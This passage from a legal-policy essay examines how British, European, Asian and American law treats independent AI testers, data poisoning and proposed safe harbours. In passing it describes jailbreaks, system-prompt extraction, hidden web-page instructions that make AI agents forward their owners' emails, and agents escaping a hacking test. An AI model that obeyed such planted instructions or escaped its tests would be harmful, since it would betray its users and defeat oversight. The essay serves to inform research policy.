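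A better reply is that a poisoned picture has no effect until the company decides to keep it, pairs it with a description and trains a model on it, whereas malicious code can run on a visitor's computer as soon as he opens the page. The company changes its own model with material that it chose and could have checked. Its copy of the picture is also accurate, so the artist has not corrupted the company's data in the usual sense.

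The artist's intention also matters. The Nightshade team says it wants to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures so that companies find it worthwhile to pay artists, and that it does not aim to break models. An artist who wants companies to leave her pictures alone may not intend any damage, but a prosecutor would have much better evidence of intent if she had written online that she hoped to ruin a certain company's next model.

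On balance, the artist has the stronger argument as long as she poisons only her own pictures on her own site. This is a prediction, since no reported court decision appears to have addressed the question. A company that sued her would have to show that her pictures, out of perhaps billions, caused the fault and at least $5,000 in losses. It would also have to explain in public where it got its training data. Companies may prefer to filter the pictures out rather than sue. In 2025 researchers presented a tool, LightShed, that detected Nightshade's changes in nearly every poisoned picture they tested and could largely remove them.

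The artist looks more sympathetic if training on public pictures infringes copyright, because she then resembles an owner protecting her property from a thief. If training is fair use, the company was entitled to copy the picture and the comparison fails. Even then, the company's right to copy the picture does not oblige her to make it suitable for training.

She takes a greater risk if she uploads poisoned pictures to a platform whose terms let it train on them, because she has then sent the material to the trainer herself, and the terms may forbid uploads that interfere with the service. A contributor who slips poisoned pictures into a shared research collection is in a worse position, because other people rely on him to label them honestly. If the collection contains X-rays and hospitals use a model trained on it, patients could be hurt and could sue him for negligence. The fact that he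 was protesting against AI companies would not help him much.

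## How do Britain, the European Union and other countries treat testers?

American researchers who test a model through their own accounts have a fairly good answer to a hacking charge, because liability under *Van Buren* depends on whether they entered a closed part of a computer. British law has no such test. Belgium and Portugal have written a defence for researchers into their criminal law, which Congress has never done. Lawmakers in both countries had conventional security flaws in mind, so the defence only partly fits AI testing.

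### The Computer Misuse Act

The main British hacking law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if she makes a computer perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. Access includes running a program or displaying data. It is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it, even if she doesn't bypass any security.

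Section 3 applies to anyone who does an act they know is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer, program or data or is reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough. The maximum sentence is ten years. The closest American offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), requires intentional damage.

Neither section has a public-interest defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal online, then suspected the website was a scam and quickly checked its security. The judge expressed regret but fined him £400. A good motive can reduce the sentence. Glenn Mangham, a student, broke into Facebook's systems in 2011 and said he had meant to help the company. An appeal court cut his prison term from eight months to four.

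### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access in Britain?

The chatbot researcher causes a computer to perform a function and intends to run the company's program, so the case against her depends on whether she had consent. She has permission to use the model, but the terms of service forbid her to jailbreak it.

The researcher's best authority is a 1999 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court, about an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts but also opened others. The Lords held that permission to see one piece of data does not cover other data of the same sort. Lord Hobhouse added that permission to view data might not include permission to copy or alter it. This suggests that "kinds" of access are things like viewing, copying and altering. The company lets its customers run the model and read the answers, and she does nothing else.

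An AI company that objected to a researcher's jailbreaks would rely on *DPP v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon, a teenager, sent his former employer about five million emails. He argued that a mail server exists to receive mail, so the owner had consented to all of them. The High Court disagreed, because the owner's implied consent did not extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. One judge suggested considering how the employer would have answered if Lennon had asked for permission first. An AI company whose terms prohibit jailbreaks would obviously have refused, and a researcher who has accepted those terms can hardly claim she didn't know that.

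*Lennon* was a section 3 case about a flood of messages, while the researcher sends a few that the system handles normally. A British court could well acquit her, but she has less protection than she would in the United States. If she extracts the system prompt, the case against her is considerably stronger, because the prompt is stored data that the company never agreed to show her. Section 3 is less of a concern if she affects only her own answers, although a prosecutor could argue that she temporarily impaired the program by making its guardrail fail. No reported British prosecution appears to have tested these points.

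The Act fits the web page case well. American lawyers have to ask whether a man who hides instructions on his own site has accessed anything, but section 1 only requires that he "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to get access to data in any computer. If he wants strangers' AI agents to send him their owners' emails, he seems to meet every part of the offence, as long as there is a sufficient link with the United Kingdom. A researcher who strips the guardrails from a downloaded model does not commit an offence under section 1, because the program is on his own computer and he controls access to it.

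In the outside system case, a prosecutor would face much the same obstacle as under the CFAA, having to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Under section 3, recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must still have known that the act itself was unauthorised, which is hard to prove if nobody was watching the agent.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) lists an incident at the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI) alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. After the incident, it stopped the work, investigated and published the results. Narayan thought that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. That view would help a victim suing for negligence. The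 government is responding with money and guidance, including a new capability to handle incidents involving AI agents. The statement does not propose changing the Computer Misuse Act or protecting testers.

### A defence for about 300 people

British governments have repeatedly agreed that the Act is a problem without amending it. Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defence in a 2023 review. In January 2025, by then a minister, he rejected amendments that he thought could "inadvertently create a loophole", according to the defence think tank RUSI.

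On December 3, 2025, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced in a speech that the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who spot and share vulnerabilities. "We shouldn't be shutting these people out," he said, according to Computer Weekly.

Parliament then passed up several opportunities to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. In February 2026 two MPs proposed reviews of the Act as additions to a cybersecurity bill, but withdrew them after assurances from ministers, according to *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* by the CyberUp Campaign, which represents companies and researchers who want reform. In March the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, and Hansard records that the Conservative opposition supported its intentions. Parliament did not adopt the defence that reformers have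 favoured, which would acquit anyone who proved that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. A jailbreak researcher could use a defence that broad.

The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, promised to update the Act through National Security Bill. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes what officials had in mind, based on people they had briefed:

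- The defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- The researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real.
- She would have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people were, or 0.4% of the profession.
- She would have to do the work herself and could not direct others to do it.

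This defence would not help the chatbot researcher even if she were one of the 300, because a jailbreak is not a scan. The plan also did not specify whether someone who tests with AI agents counts as doing the work herself. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that tying the defence to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Officials reasonably worry that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover, but a defence can address this by requiring the defendant to prove what she did and why, as the reformers' version does.

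The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. In July the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* described the National Security Bill as forthcoming, and no research defence appears to have become law by early December. For now a British tester depends on the prosecutor, who must decide whether a case is in the public interest. A police officer reassured one researcher on that basis, according to The Record, but security companies say they cannot get insurance or instruct their staff based on an informal assurance. Parliament has recently provided for only one testing defence. It concerns sexual images of children and other prohibited material, and testers cannot yet use it.

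MPs have paid more attention to the government's access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in British AI law. They include the lack of a statutory power to access models, the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, inadequate liability and weak protection for whistleblowers. AISI can test unreleased models only because companies cooperate voluntarily. The legal risk to independent testers is not one of the ten gaps. One approach the committee suggests, "criminalising misuse of models for harm", could add to that risk unless Parliament defines misuse by intent.

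### The European hacking directive

Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems requires European Union (EU) member states to make certain conduct a crime under national law, since the EU has no criminal code of its own. The directive does not bind Denmark, and Britain has left the EU.

Article 3 requires states to punish anyone who intentionally accesses all or part of an information system "without right" by breaching a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Conduct is "without right" if neither the owner nor another right holder authorised it and national law did not permit it. Articles 4 and 5 require similar offences for seriously disrupting a system and for damaging data.

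The directive sets a minimum, so a state may punish more conduct than it requires. Several states, for example, have left out the requirement for a security measure.

Some of the most useful passages for testers are in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start. Under Recital 11, a case may be minor if the damage or the risk to public or private interests is insignificant. Under Recital 17, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only basis for the prosecution. Judge Bates reached a similar conclusion in *Sandvig* seven years later. Recital 17 also mentions a tester whom a company has assigned to examine its security as someone without criminal intent.

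Recitals guide courts but do not create rights by themselves, and defendants stand trial under national law. The chatbot researcher can still make a good argument from the recitals. A company that says she acted "without right" must rely on its terms unless it can show that a guardrail is a security measure and that she infringed it. This is the same argument as the American one about gates. The directive's word "security" probably favours her, since most guardrails control what a model will say rather than keep intruders out of a system.

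### The AI Act's duty to test

European law also requires some adversarial testing. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious, large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

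The duty took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, while AISI has no comparable power.

These rules place duties on the provider but give nobody else permission to test. A researcher could correctly tell a court that the law requires somebody to jailbreak the model, but it requires the provider to do so or arrange it.

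The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more helpful. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for evaluators and find none. After release, they promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

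The code also contains a promise that resembles the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Signatories will not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the service,
- intentionally misuse confidential user data,
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public,
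- use their findings to threaten anyone, or
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are stronger than those some evaluators accepted in 2026. The word "technically" matters because it covers closing an account.

It protects only the evaluators the company has accepted. The chatbot researcher can apply, which is an improvement on programmes that relied on personal connections, but if she simply opens an account and starts testing, the company has promised her nothing. The EU's whistleblower directive would not protect her either. Since August 2026 it has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, but only if they learned of the breach through their work, so it does not cover someone who learned of it as a customer.

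### Belgium, Portugal and Germany

A 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encouraged but did not require member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. Belgium and Portugal have changed their criminal law, and Germany has drafted a change.

| | Belgium | Portugal | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since February 2023, revised in October 2024 | Decree-law of December 2025 | Ministry draft of November 2024, not enacted |
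| Who qualifies | Anyone acting without fraudulent intent or intent to harm | Anyone who seeks no financial gain beyond normal professional pay | Anyone who intends to find a security flaw and report it |
| Whom to tell | The organisation and the national cybersecurity centre | The owner, any relevant data controller and the national cybersecurity centre | The operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office |
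| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours of discovery, full report within 72 | Immediately | None stated |
| Method | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw | Only what is necessary; no phishing, password theft, malware or overloading of servers | Only what is necessary to find the flaw |
| Data and publication | No publication without the cybersecurity centre's agreement | Confidential; deletion within 10 days of the repair; data protection law applies | No special rule |
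| Civil suits barred? | Not in general | No | No |

None of the three requires the owner's permission, so they are far more useful to an independent researcher than an ordinary disclosure policy. The Belgian and Portuguese rules are law, unlike the American charging policy, so a defendant can rely on them in court.

The Belgian and Portuguese rules are stricter than the American policy in other ways. The American policy has no reporting deadline, but in Belgium a researcher who finds a flaw on Friday evening and reports it on Monday has missed the first deadline. In Portugal a freelance tester who hopes for a bounty may lose her protection, because a bounty may not count as normal professional pay.

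Belgium shields people from liability for passing on information they learned at work when they report a flaw, but it does not generally bar lawsuits over the testing itself. The German draft might have indirectly protected testers from some lawsuits. It would have declared the access not "unauthorised", so a civil claim that depends on breach of the criminal statute would also have failed.

The draft lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed, days after the ministry published it. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in 2025, but does not appear to have enacted it. So The Record's description of Germany as less restrictive than Britain is generous. German law requires the offender to overcome a security measure protecting data not meant for him, but using a password found in a company's software can be enough. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer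 €3,000 for doing this. He had been investigating a fault for one of the company's customers, and discovered that the password opened a database with the details of about 700,000 shoppers. Appeals courts let the conviction stand.

### Does an AI flaw count as a vulnerability?

The Belgian and Portuguese rules are part of the laws that implement NIS2, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, to include any event or action that could harm information systems, their users or "other persons".

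Hidden text that makes an AI assistant forward its owner's emails exploits a vulnerability on any reading. It is less clear whether an ordinary jailbreak does. Using one to obtain instructions for a weapon fits the wording, because it exploits a weakness in a digital service in a way that could harm other people. But a cybersecurity centre that sees its job as protecting systems might reply that the chatbot itself was never in danger.

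A model that ranks women below equally qualified men has no such weakness, because it does harm without anyone exploiting it. Bias and inaccuracy therefore probably fall outside these laws, and probably outside the American charging policy too. The German draft would have covered a vulnerability "or another security risk", but this would not have changed much for research on bias.

### The chatbot case in three countries

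If the chatbot researcher lived in London, she would have an arguable defence based on the meaning of consent. If that failed, she would have no other defence, however careful she was and however promptly she told the company. A prosecution seems unlikely, but only because prosecutors have higher priorities.

In Brussels, the researcher may not need the safe harbour. Under long-standing Belgian law, outsiders commit an offence by knowingly entering a system without permission, but people who exceed an existing right of access commit one only if they act with fraudulent intent or intent to harm. The researcher has an account, so she should belong to the second group, and she wants to expose a weakness without harming anyone. The law therefore protects her roughly as *Van Buren* does in the United States, although it would not protect an extortionist with the same account.

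If a court treated her as an outsider after all, the safe harbour's conditions would fit her research badly. The 24 hours start when she discovers the potential vulnerability, perhaps with her first successful jailbreak. After that she may do only what is necessary to verify and report it. Measuring how often a jailbreak works takes hundreds more attempts, which are hard to call necessary to prove that the flaw exists. She would also need the cybersecurity centre's agreement to publish. She could reduce the risk by reporting on the first day and asking the company or the centre to agree to the rest of the study.

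In Lisbon, the basic offence is entering a system without permission from the owner or the law, and a prosecutor need not prove that the tester broke a security measure. Her account gives her permission to enter, and recital 17 is a good reason not to treat a breach of the terms as cancelling that permission. If she needs the new exemption, her university salary does not disqualify her, but she must report at once and keep what she obtained confidential. The decree also rules out social engineering. That term normally means deceiving people, and a court should read it that way, so it should not cover the many jailbreaks that tell the model a false story, even though they look a little similar.

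In all three cities, the company can still close her account or sue her for breach of contract. If its servers are in Virginia, an American prosecutor could also apply the CFAA to her, even if Belgian or Portuguese law permits her testing. This adds little risk for the chatbot researcher, but it would matter to someone who relied on the Belgian safe harbour to get past a login.

### Japan and China

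The text of Japan's Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access (1999) comes closest to addressing guardrails. The Act protects computers with an "access control function", which it defines in terms of identification codes such as passwords. A person violates the Act by entering someone else's code or by sending information or commands that get around the access control. The maximum sentence is three years.

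Japan's Act in effect uses the authentication test that Judge Bates adopted two decades later. A jailbreak through one's own account seems to fall outside the Act, because a guardrail does not check who the user is. The Act clearly does cover a researcher who uses a colleague's account without permission.

The definition does not protect everyone who gets in without needing a password. In 2005 the Tokyo District Court convicted a Kyoto University researcher who had obtained personal data from a copyright association's server and shown some of it at a conference. He had used a faulty web form that required no password, but the court reasoned that he had bypassed the server's administrator password. He received a suspended eight-month sentence. By that reasoning, someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing files that staff can open only with a password may be guilty in Japan, even though the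 chatbot didn't require one.

China regulates what happens after someone discovers a security flaw. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules encourage individuals to report flaws but do not require them to. Individuals may not normally publish a flaw before the company has a fix, exaggerate the danger or release tools made for exploiting it. They also may not give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider.

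The ministry has shown that it cares who is told about a flaw first. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months, complaining that the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in a widely used program. One of the company's engineers had first reported the flaw to the American foundation responsible for the program.

China's rules cover security vulnerabilities in "network products", and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one. If it does, a researcher in Shanghai who finds a jailbreak in a Chinese model cannot discuss it with colleagues in London until it is public. That would make it difficult to check whether the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. Like the EU, China expects developers to test their own systems. Its standard for generative AI services, which gives outsiders no right to run the tests, calls for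 a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and a refusal rate of at least 95%.

### The UN cybercrime convention

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Article 7 requires each party to make intentional access to a computer system "without right" a crime. States may limit the offence to people who breach a security measure or have a dishonest or criminal intent. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 gives states much the same choice.

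Security researchers asked for an explicit exemption while governments were negotiating the UN cybercrime convention. Instead, Article 53, on prevention, suggests that states recognise "the legitimate activities of security researchers" as far as domestic law permits, so a country that permits none of these activities still complies. The article on hacking tools excludes authorised testing, but this doesn't help people who test systems without permission.

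The optional limits in Article 7 matter more, because governments are rewriting their laws to fit the treaty. *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better* (Sallehuddin and Rahim, 2026) reports that Malaysia's parliament passed a bill in mid-2026 to replace its 1997 computer crime law, partly to meet both conventions. Requiring dishonest intent protects most good-faith testers without a separate research defence, while a legislature that omits the requirement can end up with a law like Britain's and have to decide afterwards whom to exempt.

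## What would a legal safe harbour for AI testing have to contain?

American law has no general safe harbour for people who test other companies' AI systems in good faith. A legislature could create one in at least five ways, which differ in who has to prove what, whom the law binds and whether testers keep their accounts.

### Five designs

The researcher who made a shop's chatbot show her a stranger's order probably broke the CFAA, and the shop could have sued her, even though she stopped at once and reported the flaw.

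Congress could narrow the offence, for example by requiring an intent to steal, defraud or cause damage. A prosecutor would then have to prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt, and the tester would not have to prove anything. The shop would lose its CFAA claim too, because a private plaintiff has to show a violation of the Act. But the change would also protect a nosy customer who read strangers' orders and told nobody.

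An affirmative defence leaves the offence as it is but excuses a defendant who proves that she met certain conditions. A competition law amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June works this way. Anyone claiming its exemption must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and "exclusively" for a permitted purpose. A researcher who also wanted to publish a paper might fail a condition like that, just as she might fail the "solely" requirement in the Justice Department's charging policy. She would also have to pay a lawyer to present the defence.

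Immunity from civil suits would stop the shop from suing her but would not stop a prosecutor from charging her. The drafters would have to decide whose claims the immunity blocks. The stranger whose address she saw never agreed to the test, and a broad immunity would take away his right to sue as well.

A ban on retaliation would forbid the shop from closing her account to punish her. Whistleblower laws already protect employees from being fired in retaliation. For someone who studies a company's model, such a ban could matter more than protection from lawsuits.

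A right of access would go furthest by requiring companies to let qualified people test their systems. She could then have asked the shop for a copy of the chatbot with invented customers. The European Union already makes the largest online platforms give vetted researchers access to data. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford policy brief by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, argues that the EU's rules on platform research are a precedent for requiring companies to protect AI researchers. Access costs companies more than the other designs, and somebody has to decide who qualifies.

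### Ten state bills without a safe harbour

State legislatures have passed several laws on the most advanced models, often called frontier models, but these deal with the companies that develop them. In August 2026, Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours for security researchers, reviewed ten such bills from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten created offences or liability for researchers, and that none gave them a safe harbour.

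The review mainly covered people who use a model to test other systems, such as a consultant who has an AI agent look for vulnerabilities in a client's network. The four laws do not seem to protect people who test the models themselves either.

The bills describe the danger differently. Michigan's covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and does not distinguish a criminal from a consultant working for a client. California's law and several others cover a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a consultant who directs the model herself, but might include one who leaves an agent to scan the client's network overnight.

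Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), excludes authorized testing from its definition of a cyberattack. Governor Ned Lamont signed the Act on May 27, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). To commit a cyberattack under the Act, someone must access a computer or its data "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and must also impair the integrity or availability of data or a system. A scan that a client has agreed to is therefore not a cyberattack, even if it crashes a server. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states.

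However, the definition applies only within section 2 of the Act, which protects whistleblowers. Disclose.io says the definition keeps authorised tests out of the risks a developer "must plan for", but section 2 does not require developers to plan for cyberattacks. It bars them from punishing employees for certain reports about dangerous conduct, and by January 1, 2027 the largest developers must let relevant staff report anonymously. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation. Section 2 does not protect outside testers, because they are not employees, and the definition does not change the state's computer crime law or the CFAA.

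Copying the definition into a hacking law would also leave open the old question of whether a jailbreak "exceeds granted authorization" when the company's terms forbid it. The chatbot researcher would usually still be safe, but only because she damages nothing.

Section 2 does mention deliberately triggered failures. It singles out, among others, employees responsible for the risk that a model will deceive its developer to escape control, but it excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit such use". California's law has a similar exclusion for the incidents that developers must report. Without it, developers might have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception. The exclusion is fairly narrow, since a test of hacking ability, such as the one OpenAI's models escaped from in July, is not designed to elicit deception.

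Since October 1, 2026, the Connecticut Act has also required companies that sell AI subscriptions to the state's consumers to tell them beforehand what limits may be imposed in response to their conduct, and whether the company can cut off access. A researcher in Hartford should therefore know that she could lose her account, but the Act does not stop the company from closing it.

### Could safety laws make models refuse researchers?

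Disclose.io thinks the state laws could hurt researchers indirectly, but it labels this an inference, and none of the laws requires that result.

The argument starts from the duty, in most of the bills, to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The thresholds are very high. California's law, for example, concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, far more harm than any ordinary security test causes. But a developer has to act before the damage occurs by restricting the capability that might cause it, which means deciding which requests the model should refuse. A consultant with a signed contract may make the same request as a criminal. The developer has a legal reason to refuse both and, under most of the bills, no duty to check whether either has permission.

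By the same reasoning, a developer that has told a regulator how it prevents misuse may be quicker to suspend a customer who keeps trying to defeat its guardrails, even if she is only testing them.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has happened. AI companies refused requests for help with hacking before any of these laws existed, as Disclose.io acknowledges, and the incidents of 2026 have given them other reasons to be strict. Section 2 of the Connecticut Act contains no duty to reduce risks, so it cannot have this effect through such a duty.

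A better definition would not be enough, because a filter has no access to the consultant's contract. Disclose.io therefore distinguishes a definition from a safe harbour, which would bar the developer from treating an authorised test as misuse. The developer would still need a way to verify the authorisation.

### Texas and Colorado: protection for a company's own tests

Two states have written adversarial testing into their AI laws, though only one of those laws remains. Both states wrote the provisions to benefit the companies they regulate.

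Since January 1, 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has forbidden, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally encourages self-harm or crime, or that is meant to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and penalties for a violation that cannot be cured run from $80,000 to $200,000. Under section 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter that contains these rules, a defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

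Read literally, this defence does not require the company to fix what it found. The legislature may have thought such a requirement unnecessary, because the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. But a company that discovered a violation, did not fix it and was then sued could still try to rely on the defence.

The defence is also needed less often than it seems. If a company's testers discover that its chatbot encourages self-harm, and nobody meant it to, the company has probably not broken the rule, which requires intent. The defence matters more for rules that do not depend on intent, such as the requirement that healthcare providers disclose their use of AI to patients. A company testing an unreleased system faces little risk even without the defence, since the attorney general cannot seek penalties for a system that nobody has deployed.

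A company can also use the defence if it learns of a violation through feedback from a developer, a deployer or any "other person". So if the chatbot researcher reports a violation, her report can protect the company, although nothing in the chapter protects her. The defence at least gives companies a reason to read outsiders' reports.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had two protections for testing. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system solely for a company's own tests to find or prevent discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The Act also gave a defence to anyone who discovered and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming. The ACLU quoted this wording in a presentation that listed the defence among its concerns about the Act.

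Neither protection took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the old Act was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027 and contains neither the exclusion nor the defence.

Losing the exclusion probably changes little. The new law covers systems that influence decisions about real people in areas such as jobs, housing and loans, and a company that tests its software on invented applicants isn't making decisions about real people. The law also does not treat someone as a developer if they build and use a system only for research and make no such decisions with it.

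The loss of the old defence, which rewarded companies for finding and fixing problems, may matter more. Developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about "known limitations", so a developer that tests its product thoroughly will have more to disclose than one that does not. The attorney general normally gives a company 60 days to cure a violation, but need not do so if the company acted knowingly. If a developer finds a serious fault and keeps quiet, its own test results may be the best evidence against it.

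### Proposals to change federal law

A state can change its own computer crime law, but only Congress can change the CFAA. EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) calls for limiting the Act to malicious break-ins, so that accessing data in a way the owner dislikes is never a crime for someone already authorised to access it. It also calls for lighter penalties and fewer of the overlapping offences that let prosecutors charge the same conduct more than once. EFF considers the charging policy an important step that still falls far short of protecting researchers.

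EFF suggests starting from Aaron's Law, a bill that Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced in 2013. It would have limited unauthorised access under the CFAA to knowingly getting around a technical or physical barrier meant to keep unauthorised people out. This would have ended prosecutions based only on terms of service, but it would not clearly settle whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access, because a company could call its guardrail a technical barrier. A modern version would need to say whether a control on what a permitted user may ask counts as a technical barrier.

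The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that supported the 2024 copyright petition, is more concerned with research that existing protections leave out. It wants AI-specific legislation to cover tests for discrimination, inaccuracy and other faults that are not security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives organisations broad protection from liability when they share information about security threats. The Act may not protect a company that warns a competitor about a biased model.

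In the Stanford brief, Klyman and colleagues ask for more. They want governments to impose the legal and technical safe harbours from the 2024 proposal if companies do not adopt them voluntarily. The protection would cover research into any flaw in a general-purpose AI system, including outputs that the company's terms prohibit but the law allows. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024.

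The argument for compulsion is that voluntary promises have had uneven results. In July 2023, leading AI companies told the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, Klyman and colleagues found that few offered concrete protection for good-faith safety research. Some did respond to criticism. Anthropic, for example, began paying for reports of certain jailbreaks after the researchers published their original paper.

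### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress have proposed versions of several of these protections for other people. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a June 2026 draft that would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditors would get sufficient access to company materials and immunity from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law would be protected from retaliation, with remedies including double back pay.

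The draft therefore contains immunity, access and a ban on retaliation, but the summary lists none of these for independent testers. Developers would also have to let maintainers of important open-source software use their models to make that software more secure, but this would not include a right to test the models for flaws.

One provision of the draft could increase the risk for researchers who have to give systems false information during tests. It would raise the maximum fines for mail, wire and bank fraud from $1 million to $2 million and increase the penalties when someone uses AI. The summary includes no exception for research.

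The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed it with a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 and the House sent to two committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte's office emphasises transparency and independent assessments of large developers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced the same week, would create a framework for testing frontier models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

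The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three representatives outlined on November 19. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not mention protecting outside testers, but the sponsors have not finished the text and are asking experts for suggestions. No federal bill from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been written to create a safe harbour for independent AI research.

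### Objections

Critics worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. Most attackers could not prove good faith afterwards, because they keep customers' data or demand money. A thief caught before he has taken anything is harder to deal with, because he may look like a researcher who has not yet written her report. A short reporting deadline would help tell them apart, but an honest person can easily miss one as short as Belgium's 24 hours.

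A company's automated filters cannot use proof of research that arrives after they have acted. Suppose they suspend 10,000 accounts in a month, 100 of them belonging to genuine researchers. If half of the other 9,900 customers also say they were doing research, the company receives 5,050 claims, of which only about 2% are true. It cannot investigate them all quickly, and restoring every account in the meantime would be dangerous.

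Vetting the 100 researchers in advance would make the company's task much easier. The law could let the company suspend anyone else immediately but require a prompt independent review.

Another objection to vetting is that it favours insiders. Companies generally choose who joins their research programmes, and Klyman and colleagues warn of favouritism. A government register can be just as narrow, as the British plan for about 300 accredited people shows. An artist who discovers that an image generator copies films may have no university to vouch for him. The best answer is to require registration only for special privileges, such as access to a model without guardrails or an account that filters will not suspend, and to let anyone who behaves responsibly use the defence in court.

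Publishing a flaw may also help attackers. This risk is more serious for AI than for ordinary software, because a developer may have no complete fix for a jailbreak, and the same prompt may work on competitors' models. If the weights are public, the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. A safe harbour can require testers to tell the company first, wait a fixed period before publishing, and leave out the exact prompts. But the wait has to end even if the company has fixed nothing. Otherwise it could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it. Attackers may also have found the flaw already, in which case secrecy mainly prevents customers from protecting themselves.

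### What the statute would need

A safe harbour that met these objections would probably combine designs. Congress could narrow the CFAA so that it clearly excludes someone who uses her own account and opens nobody else's data. A defence could then protect testers who do cross a boundary but take no more than they need and report what they find. The details would matter as much as the design:

- It should cover bias, inaccuracy and harmful outputs as well as security flaws.
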